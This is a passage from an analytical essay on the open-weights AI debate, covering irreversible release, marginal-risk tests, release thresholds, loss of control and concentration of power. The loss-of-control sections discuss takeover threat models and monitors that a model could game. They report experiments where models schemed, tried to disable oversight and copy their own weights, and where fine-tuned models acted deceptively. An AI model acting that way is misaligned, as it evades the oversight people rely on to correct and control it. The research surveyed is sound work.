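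The camps would still disagree about some tests. Under the Linux Foundation's framework, developers who write their own benchmarks must publish them in full. Publishing ordinary coding tests is harmless, but a benchmark that measures whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain dangerous information. Safety advocates would rather show such tests only to a few vetted evaluators. Openness advocates could accept that exception and still object if companies used it to withhold everything else.

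Companies' interests are probably a bigger obstacle to the shared demands than the disagreement between the camps. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, competition discourages them from describing their use of computing power, and reporting risks could expose them to liability. These pressures apply whether or not a company publishes its weights.

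## The argument about releases that cannot be undone

Safety advocates' best-known argument starts from the fact that a developer cannot take a model back after publishing its weights. If the security firms that tested GLM-5.3 had missed something serious, for example, Z.ai could not have recalled the model.

### From permanence to caution

Seger and colleagues gave an early statement of the argument in 2023. It runs in four steps:

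1. A release is permanent. Even if the developer offers a corrected version, an attacker who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install it.
2. Users can remove safeguards, sometimes with very little effort. In 2023 people could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code.
3. Nobody can therefore correct a mistaken release. Such mistakes are easy to make, because developers have often learned what a model can do only after deploying it.
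4. Waiting has value. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse and colleagues point out, so a developer that waits keeps both choices.

Openness has mostly helped defenders of ordinary software, which seems to count against this caution. Outsiders find a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers fix it, and users install the fix. Seger and colleagues expect this to work less well for highly capable models, because research on a model's flaws takes more time and money and the fixes are often hard to make. Open release also lets attackers study weaknesses that they would otherwise have struggled to find.

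They concluded only that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish at first, but might become safe to publish once safeguards had improved and society was better prepared. They were concerned about extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level that would make such harm possible, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might. Developers have since published several generations of open models. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

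### Why permanence is not enough

The value of waiting depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for five years but has a 5% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a loss of 1,000 units. Publishing it today brings 50 units of benefit and an expected loss of 50, for a net value of zero. Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. A developer that waits loses the first year's benefit but has a 95% chance of collecting the other 40 units, for an expected value of 38, so waiting is better.

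If the possible loss is only 100 units, publishing today is worth 45 units and waiting is worth 38, so waiting is worse by 7. The two choices are equally good when the possible loss is 240 units. The release is equally permanent in every version of this example, and only the size of the possible harm changes which choice is better.

The fact that a release cannot be undone is a reason to take more care over a dangerous model, but it does not show that a model is dangerous. Nobody can recall weak models such as Ai2's tiny Olmicro either, but few people would want Ai2 to hold them back. The same is true of published research and most software. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of encryption programs because criminals might use them. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

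The example also assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. If nobody tests the model during the year, the developer faces the same gamble afterwards and has lost a year of benefits. The example further assumes that no one else releases an equivalent model during that year. Özcan and colleagues describe a 2025 case that casts doubt on this second assumption. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general measure of ability. That measure did not test for weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But one company's restraint does little to protect people if another company releases a model with the same dangerous ability a few weeks later.

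### The six-step test of marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied to arguments like Seger's in February 2024. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that favoured openness, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative. The group accepted that open release is irreversible, but asked how much worse off it would leave the world. For example, an open language model can provide accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of that information is already on the internet.

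Their test has six steps, which an analyst applies to one kind of misuse at a time. One of their own examples is sexual images of real people, altered without their consent:

1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who would do it and with what resources. The people who make these images are typically individuals or online groups, and their targets are people they know or public figures.
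2. *Establish the risk that exists without open models.* People used Photoshop for this long before AI image generators existed, and users of a single Telegram bot built on older techniques had made more than 100,000 such images.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* The software runs on ordinary devices and is hard to suppress, but social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
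4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Here there is plenty. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and others without any expertise can then use the tuned model. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.* Stopping the spread of the general image generators is not feasible, since many of them run on a phone. Cracking down on models that someone has tuned for this purpose, and on the distribution of the images, is feasible.
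6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* In this case the analysts assume that people will go on misusing models already released, even if future ones have strong safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this area, but not when used to search for flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for that, defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

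That second finding is now nearly three years old, and the sixth step shows which parts to recheck. It depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Z.ai's admission that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected casts doubt on the second. Sayash Kapoor, the lead author, seems to agree. He and fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI might once again upset that balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

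Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. The six studies did not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about what to do when evidence is missing. Under the marginal-risk test, someone has to show that a release adds harm, so missing evidence tends to favour publishing. By Seger and colleagues' reasoning, a developer that cannot rule out extreme harm should wait. Both approaches are reasonable for some models. Requiring proof of harm before withholding a model is sensible when the worst outcome is more spam, but much harder to defend when that proof might come from an epidemic.

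The test also has limits that its authors admit. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks or consider the downsides of withholding a model, so it can't by itself determine whether to publish. It also can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. This second limit matters more for an open model, because its developer cannot act when such a danger appears.

### Ten releases that each look acceptable

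A series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten releases raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the level just before. A reviewer who accepts increases of up to 5% will approve all ten, but together they raise the risk by about 63%, because 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. It concludes that companies or regulators must decide how much total risk they will tolerate, then compare each release with that fixed level. If the reviewers in the example had set a limit of 125, they would have rejected the fifth release. The report also notes that better defences can offset the increases. If society cut the risk by 5% after each release, it would be about 98 after the ten releases, slightly below where it began.

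The risks from real releases may not add up this neatly. A tenth model that helps only with what the ninth could already do adds almost no risk, and nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack to within 5%. The example shows that a rule can fail even if everyone applies it honestly, but it can't show how much the actual risk has risen.

The objection applies more to how developers use the marginal-risk test than to the test as Kapoor and colleagues wrote it. In the second step, they assess the risk in a world without open models, which is a fixed baseline. But they also allow comparisons with closed models, and a developer will naturally compare its new model with whatever is already available. Both of those baselines rise over time.

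In August 2025, for example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore added little compared with those models. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' score. A reviewer who compared gpt-oss only with its rivals would not have noticed how capable all of them had become.

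### Setting a threshold for open weights

Anyone who sets a fixed limit must decide where to put it and whether it should be the same for open and closed models. Tse and colleagues address both questions in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. It applies only to open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match those of frontier models, so it avoids restricting weak models. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control.

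The framework borrows its limits from a more general one that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting closer to them. To decide how much margin of safety an open model needs, evaluators consider four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* means where people will run the model and under what supervision. Users may put an open model into a hospital's systems or a personal project, and the developer will not know.
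- *Threat source* means who or what might cause the harm. The people range from ordinary users who copy published tricks to organisations with as much skill and computing power as the developer. A professional team can also strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.
- *Enabling capability* means what the model makes possible. Evaluators should judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could produce through fine-tuning.
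- *Societal resilience* means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can offset. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in a few years if defences improve.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a test of hacking ability runs from 0 to 100, and evaluators consider 70 dangerous. A closed model might score 80 without its safeguards but only 30 in the form that customers use. It passes for as long as the company keeps the safeguards working. If the company published the weights, the model would still score 30 on the day of release, but it would score 80 once somebody had removed the safeguards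 by fine-tuning it. A score of 30 that is acceptable for the closed version would therefore be too high for the open one.

How much lower the threshold should be for open models depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If people can routinely get past them, the closed model's real score is also close to 80, and the two thresholds should be close together. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is "less clean in practice", partly because customers can sometimes use a company's own fine-tuning service to weaken a model's safeguards. They also suggest that open models' thresholds could rise over time, as outside users identify threats and defenders use the weights.

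Evaluators then place the model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with documentation and some monitoring. A red-zone model stays unpublished until a new evaluation clears it. Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only with extra protection. A closed developer can check customers' identities and filter their requests, but those measures no longer work once the weights are public. The developer of an open model would instead release it in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer it through its own service while evaluators decide about the weights. If evaluators move a model into the red zone after publication, others must respond, such as hosting sites and the people who defend likely targets.

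The framework is more specific about procedure than about where a particular model belongs. Tse and colleagues want evaluators to make a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, without a formula for combining them, and accept that people with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. Their example of a well-staged release is GLM-5.3, a model made by Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework. The boiling-frog problem also partly remains, because they recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and only light checks for models well below it, and that frontier keeps moving. To compensate, they tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

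### Tiers and adaptation periods

Özcan and colleagues also reject a simple choice between open and closed, but they want government to have a larger role, with AI safety institutes leading the work on thresholds and test methods. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model crossed a threshold but would be valuable to science, its developer could allow only researchers with verified credentials to download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. A more restrictive option is a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights.

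Sandboxes look safer than restricted downloads, given how quickly Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. A stolen medical database is harmful too, but anyone with suitable computers can use a leaked model. Özcan and colleagues also accept that a few models may never be safe enough for any access tier, which would leave most of the world unable to use them.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, doubts that such permanent restrictions would work. She argues that the frontier becomes more expensive to reach every year, while any fixed level of ability becomes rapidly cheaper once someone has reached it. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep a given hacking ability out of circulation would therefore have to monitor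 more and more people, with less and less success.

She proposes instead treating the time between a dangerous ability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, stockpile protective equipment, or help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for this kind of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), reasoning that controlling who develops AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

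Toner would lengthen the buffer with limited delays before open release and better forecasts of which abilities are coming. She thinks it may not always be long enough, because several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm the effort. She also says her argument does not cover the risk of AI systems taking over. The buffer shrinks as the capability lag shrinks. That lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro by the estimate quoted earlier, and few governments could rebuild a vaccine programme in that time.

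A buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also favour resilience over restrictions, describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They blame a political system in which a president can put pressure on a few AI companies far more easily than Congress, several agencies and thousands of local bodies can act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. This weakens the case for relying on adaptation alone, but also the case for delaying releases, because delay without preparation only postpones the problem.

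### Who accepts a line, and where

Safety advocates disagree most about how long a restriction should last. Seger and colleagues, like Toner, see holding back a dangerous model mainly as a way to gain time. Özcan and colleagues would wait for credible evidence that the risks are manageable, however long that takes, and MIRI would block any model that meaningfully helps people cause significant harm. Toner suspects that many advocates of strict controls really want a delay of a year or two, and thinks they provoke needless fights by talking as if the controls should last forever.

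Some developers of open models also accept limits on release. By signing up to the framework with Concordia AI, Z.ai has committed on paper to suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, another company that favours openness, acknowledges that open models carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible. The company supports safety testing, staged releases and help for defenders, and is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If that worked, a company could release a model with most of its abilities and withhold the dangerous ones.

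Kapoor and Narayanan oppose any restrictions on open weights. They would accept voluntary testing before release because it could give defenders more time, and they concede that limits on access might help in the short run. But they argue that to enforce a lasting limit, governments would need to license models and control what researchers may publish, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still undermine the limit. They ask supporters of stronger controls to say where those controls would stop, for instance whether every new model would need approval.

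Advocates from the free-software tradition object to tiers for a different reason. A model that only approved researchers can download does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, however many researchers are approved. These advocates could still support a staged release that ends with the model open to everybody. Toner's delay and most of the yellow zone would meet that condition, but a permanently restricted tier would not.

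## The argument about losing control of AI

Arguments about thresholds and tiers mostly concern misuse. Safety advocates also fear that a capable AI system might act against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that nobody could readily stop it. Some supporters of open weights suspect that this fear is the real reason anyone opposes open weights. Scott Alexander, who shares the fear, calls their suspicion "a reasonable inference" in Astral Codex Ten. The suspicion is partly right, because loss of control divides the camps more deeply than misuse does, but people who are equally afraid of losing control disagree about whether open weights make it more likely.

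### Misuse dominates the public debate

In his July reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei briefly mentioned "serious alignment problems" at the end of a sentence about cyberattacks and biological attacks. The Microsoft letter he was answering opens with a comparison to the open-source programmers of the 1980s, which suits a debate about who should have AI but doesn't address whether AI might act on its own.

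Specialists also often discuss open-weight models and loss of control separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international scientific meeting, lists open-weight models under misuse and covers loss of control in a separate entry about companies that use AI to automate their own development work. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he worried about loss of control. But when he asked whether certain models should be open source, even his example was one of misuse, a model that might help someone create a bioweapon, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

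There are good reasons to emphasize misuse. Criminals already exist, and their motives are easy to understand. The risk of misuse also differs fairly clearly between open and closed models, because a criminal can remove an open model's safeguards. It takes a longer argument to show that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely.

### How publishing weights could make it worse

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for keeping the most capable systems closed because a company that notices its own system misbehaving can switch it off, but cannot switch off downloaded copies. Open weights could also make an escape harder to notice, since it is normal to find an open model on a stranger's server, while a closed model found there has either been stolen or escaped.

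A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, and lets it work towards a goal without asking permission at each step. Anyone can do this with open weights, and some people will choose terrible goals. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a safety writer's early 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of ChaosGPT. An anonymous developer built this crude agent in April 2023 and told it to destroy humanity and attain immortality. It did no serious harm, and it relied on OpenAI's closed models, so OpenAI could have cut off its access.

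Fine-tuning can also undo alignment training. Users have fine-tuned thousands of open models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The worry about misuse is that such a model will answer any question. Fine-tuning might also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, which is the worry about loss of control. In one experiment that the safety writer describes, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. When given requests unrelated to code, the models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. These models were far from able to seize power, and companies that let customers fine-tune closed models face the same problem. But the researchers had trained in only one narrow bad habit, and someone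 customising an open model might do something similar by accident.

A model may also become more dangerous long after its release. A commenter on the post cites Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. In February 2025 researchers published 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, which anyone could use to cheaply turn the old model into one that reasons at length before it answers. If later techniques can add the ability to do AI research in the same way, tests at release will underestimate the danger. The commenter would therefore judge models by how much computing power went into training them and how well they predict text, since neither depends on what people have learned to do with them so far.

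### Why closed laboratories might lose control first

In August 2024 the safety writer spent a week at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and asked several control researchers about open models. These researchers design ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. Most worried much less about open models than about models inside the laboratories. They expected the laboratories to stay far enough ahead that any loss-of-control problem would appear there first, giving the world time to deal with open models. This is one person's account of a week of conversations, but it is consistent with the separate entries in the Singapore Consensus.

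Laboratories also give their systems opportunities that someone with a downloaded model usually can't. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers now use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. A misaligned model doing that work could influence the training of its successors. It would also have access to far more computing power. Alexander points out that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. Another commenter on the 2025 post notes that open weights do not come with the computing power to run them. This limit matters much more for an AI system that might need an enormous number of copies of itself to take over anything than for a terrorist who wants a set of instructions.

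Openness advocates add that outsiders can find problems in open models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open models should be "significantly safer" against unintentional harm, including a model replicating itself, because more people can examine them. Tse and colleagues agree that some alignment research requires direct access to a model's weights. What researchers learn this way may also apply to closed models trained with similar methods. Still, finding a flaw in an open model does not fix it in every copy, and nobody yet has a reliable way to read a model's intentions from its weights.

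### Why Alexander stays neutral

Alexander argues that open weights add little to the risk of an AI takeover, whether or not companies learn to align AI. At present nobody knows how to align it, so the big companies do not have a safe technology that hobbyists could make unsafe. If the companies did learn to align their systems, they would be about six months ahead of the best open models. Their aligned AIs could use that time to warn people and prepare, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

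Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a company might keep a misaligned model in check with monitoring and restricted access, without ever aligning it. An equally misaligned open model could then come out some months later, and people would run it without those restrictions. The lead may also be shorter than the six months he assumes, since Raschka's December estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months.

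His political argument depends on his view that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once they start. A clever AI would hide its plans until it was ready, so nobody could react in time, but he expects misuse to start small. He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore thinks an early attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments act. He raises the best objection himself, that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack before a huge one.

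None of this shows that open weights are safe, and Alexander does not claim it does. He is also neutral partly because he expects a fight against supporters of open weights to fail. Someone who expected to win could accept most of his other premises and still support restrictions.

### Why Concordia AI and Z.ai left it out

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because, they write, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

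In practice, Tse and colleagues have not excluded loss of control completely. The red lines they borrow include some for it, so a developer that followed the framework would suspend the release of a model that crossed one. They also describe several parts of the safety advocates' argument under other names. They list the erosion of a model's alignment, which can happen even when it is fine-tuned on harmless data, as an accident risk. They warn that a flaw such as the ability to game monitoring could spread from one open model to many products built on it. They want model cards to cover the monitoring of a model's reasoning because a model could form a harmful plan while its answers look compliant. If a customised agent did serious damage after its alignment had eroded, they might call it an accident, while a safety advocate would call it loss of control.

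Z.ai publishes weights, so it has an interest in the exclusion, but Concordia AI is a safety organisation. The lack of evidence is also weaker support than it sounds because, as Özcan and colleagues argued about misuse, the absence of a catastrophe does not show that a practice is safe. Researchers could look for evidence now by asking several teams to fine-tune a capable open model for ordinary jobs, then testing whether the customised versions resist oversight more often than the original. If they found no difference across many models, the exclusion would be much easier to defend.

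### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will lose control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people can control AI the way they already control other complicated systems. Engineers can audit a system, monitor it, limit its access to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They say companies have a reason to do this, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

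"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Measurements could not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way, because that depends on events that have not happened yet.

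They also doubt the well-known story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. They argue that such a system would fail at smaller tasks long before anyone gave it that much power. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They treat deception, where a system behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave, as an engineering problem.

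This argument is weakest for open models. It assumes that organisations try a system on minor tasks and expand its responsibilities gradually, but a person who downloads a model can skip these steps. In their more recent Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the same two authors accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI slowly. A careless hobbyist doesn't have to wait either. Testing has also become less reliable since 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

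Other critics reject the whole approach. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. The two sides have since written a joint article. A critic in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about control, but suspects that their policy conclusions may be correct, arguing that if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders.

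Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting open-source AI would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but would risk "unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it is not. Restricting AI to a few organisations might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. They do not think a compromise can remove this tension.

The best support for the claim that loss of control is the deepest disagreement is that the same release protects people if one view of AI is right and endangers everyone if the other is. When the camps argue about misuse, they mostly disagree about how much a release helps attackers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now and prepare better to change course. That advice is difficult to follow, because a government that changes course cannot recover the weights companies have already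 published.

### The case that nobody has a plan

The safety writer takes loss of control as seriously as Alexander does, but thinks that open models are at least as dangerous as the laboratories. The writer's four objections are all to the idea that a warning from the laboratories would protect everyone else:

- Companies might keep quiet. In early 2025 even Anthropic, whose commitments the writer thought were probably the strongest, promised to publish summaries of its safety evaluations only for models it had deployed.
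- Experts might not agree that they had seen a warning. Buck Shlegeris, a control researcher, doubted this in August 2024 because experts had failed to agree even on what the text of SB 1047 said.
- Some companies might continue to publish weights anyway. One would be enough, since public access to a single capable model carries roughly the same risk as access to all of them.
- No government had committed to stopping them.

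One control researcher replied in the comments that the world would still be better off if the more powerful developers had aligned or controlled their models, because those models could defend against misaligned ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, expects closed models to be powerful enough to neutralise any threat from open ones. The safety writer answers in a February 2026 follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate...*, that this would require something like worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, within about two years. The writer also argues in an earlier post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, that open models may be much riskier if the laboratories slow down. A slowdown that made the laboratories safer could also shorten their lead.

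The writer does not support a ban, however. Enforcing one would take severe penalties and intensive surveillance in every major country, and the writer considers open models an important public good and a check on the power of the leading laboratories.

### Two cases with invented numbers

These arguments depend mainly on beliefs about how likely AI systems are to be both misaligned and capable enough to be hard to stop, whether closed developers would encounter the danger before anyone published a comparable model, and whether defenders could use the warning.

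Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures in which companies continue to publish capable models. All the numbers here are invented. In both cases below, capable, misaligned systems threaten a disaster in 100 of these futures. Suppose also that a ban on open weights would itself cause an equally bad disaster in 10 of the 1,000, by leaving too few people with too much power.

| What happens in the 100 dangerous futures | Early-warning case | Missed-warning case |
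|---|---|---|
| A closed developer loses control of its own system first | 30 | 10 |
| A closed developer gives a warning and defenders act in time | 62 | 20 |
| An open model causes the disaster | 8 | 70 |

In the early-warning case, a ban would prevent at most 8 disasters and cause 10. It would not prevent the 30 that start inside laboratories, so safety advocates should concentrate on those. This is close to Alexander's position. In the missed-warning case, a ban that worked perfectly would prevent 70 disasters and cause 10, so it would be much better than no ban. Both cases assume the same chance that dangerous systems will appear.

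The chance that dangerous systems appear matters too. If they appeared in only 10 of the 1,000 futures, and warnings failed as often as in the missed-warning case, open models would cause 7 disasters and a ban would again be worse than no ban. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI can therefore be very pessimistic about warnings and still oppose a ban. A ban might also be hard to enforce. If it prevented only a tenth of the 70 disasters in the missed-warning case, it would prevent 7 and cause 10. This is roughly why the safety writer is so alarmed about open models but doesn't want to ban them.

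Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on calculations of this kind. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe. They are right that nobody should choose a policy from numbers like these. Forecasters' sincere guesses are not much better, since they often differ by orders of magnitude. The example is useful only for identifying which belief two people disagree about.

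### Which beliefs evidence could change

Evidence could most easily change people's minds about whether closed developers would encounter the danger first. Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones, and the Llama 3 example suggests repeating the measurement after updating older open models with new techniques. They can also record whose AI systems are involved in incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, belonged to a closed developer. It is harder to check whether a company would report a danger honestly, because outsiders would need access to its unreleased models.

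A government could also partly test whether defenders would act on a warning. It could tell hosting sites and cloud companies, as an exercise, that a particular open model was dangerous, and then count how many copies were still easy to get a month later. The exercise wouldn't show whether a government would accept the economic cost of acting on a real warning. Alexander describes a history of slow preparation and strong reaction, which is encouraging if the first disaster is small but wouldn't help if it were an AI takeover.

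Beliefs about how likely AI systems are to be both capable and misaligned are the hardest to change, and evidence can raise that estimate more easily than lower it. In December 2024 researchers tested leading models in six settings that gave them a reason to scheme, meaning to pursue a goal covertly. Several did, including Meta's open Llama 3.1. Some tried to disable their oversight or copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. According to the safety writer, researchers disagreed about whether this was worrying. Similar behaviour from more capable models in ordinary use would probably persuade more people that such systems are likely. Good behaviour would reassure Narayanan and Kapoor, but not someone who expects a dangerous system to behave well until it is ready to act.

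Studying the inside of models, as well as their behaviour, might eventually produce evidence that persuades both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the need for evidence could be a reason to favour open models, because open models help researchers study the risks. They add that closed models might be easier to monitor in use, so a policy that improves one kind of evidence about misalignment may make the other harder to collect.

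## The argument about concentrated power

Anyone who wants to restrict open models to keep AI under control has to say who should control it. Openness advocates press this point hard, but safety advocates were already raising it among themselves in 2016. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and decide its values. She added that the safety community disagreed about how open AI research should be. Both camps still fear concentrated power, but they disagree about which policies would cause it.

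### How power could concentrate

The most familiar danger is a market with few suppliers. A hospital that builds its records system around one company's closed model must accept that company's prices, and may lose much of its work if the company withdraws the model. The signatories of Microsoft's July letter want open weights partly to protect customers from this dependence. They add that if a society relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure. The Cato Institute worries more about governments, and sees open models as a defence against top-down interference with people's access to information and services. An official who wants to change the information people get from AI can pressure three or four companies, but cannot easily pressure everyone who has a copy of the weights.

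Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more sudden danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse to help. Advanced AI could do those people's jobs. A leader might staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might secretly train a model to serve one person's interests, in a way that later users could not detect. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei similarly warns that an authoritarian government could use better AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people.

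Power could also shift without anyone plotting it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Some oil-rich states neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil rather than from taxing people's work. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in that position. Drago and Laine expect the change to start in companies, which would first stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss the layers above them, and in a few cases replace even the chief executive. Governments and firms would then have little reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

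*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from governments and firms to culture. It argues that people influence these systems both deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and simply because the systems cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. If AI replaced workers, both kinds of influence would weaken together, because people without wages would have less to spend and no labour to withhold in a strike.

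Unlike the others, Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of the power might go to AI systems instead of a small group of people, because companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI decide. In their milder scenario, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy is heading. In the harsher one, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

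*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, since people who lose their jobs can vote for governments that promise to slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Neither outcome has happened yet, and it would be hard to tell early on which one was coming.

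### Two sets of remedies

Openness advocates would distribute the models widely. Drago and Laine favour this approach and cite the personal computer as a precedent. They argue that without it, computing would have remained a tool that helped large organisations consolidate power. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive for as long as possible. Later, when AI can do most jobs, each person would own AI systems that work for them and earn them an income.

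Open weights matter to this plan mainly because they could lower the price of AI. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that can do a skilled job and costs $20,000 a year. A company would save money by replacing an employee with it, but few individuals could afford one of their own. A developer with no competition might keep the price there for a long time, but that would be harder if a comparable model were free to download.

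Many safety advocates would instead accept a small number of frontier developers and bind them with audits, laws and international agreements, because inspectors can visit five companies but not five thousand. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives an early version of another reason, that openness could make the race to build advanced AI closer. A careful developer with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still finish first. If sharing its methods cut that lead to one month, it would have to choose between doing the safety work and winning.

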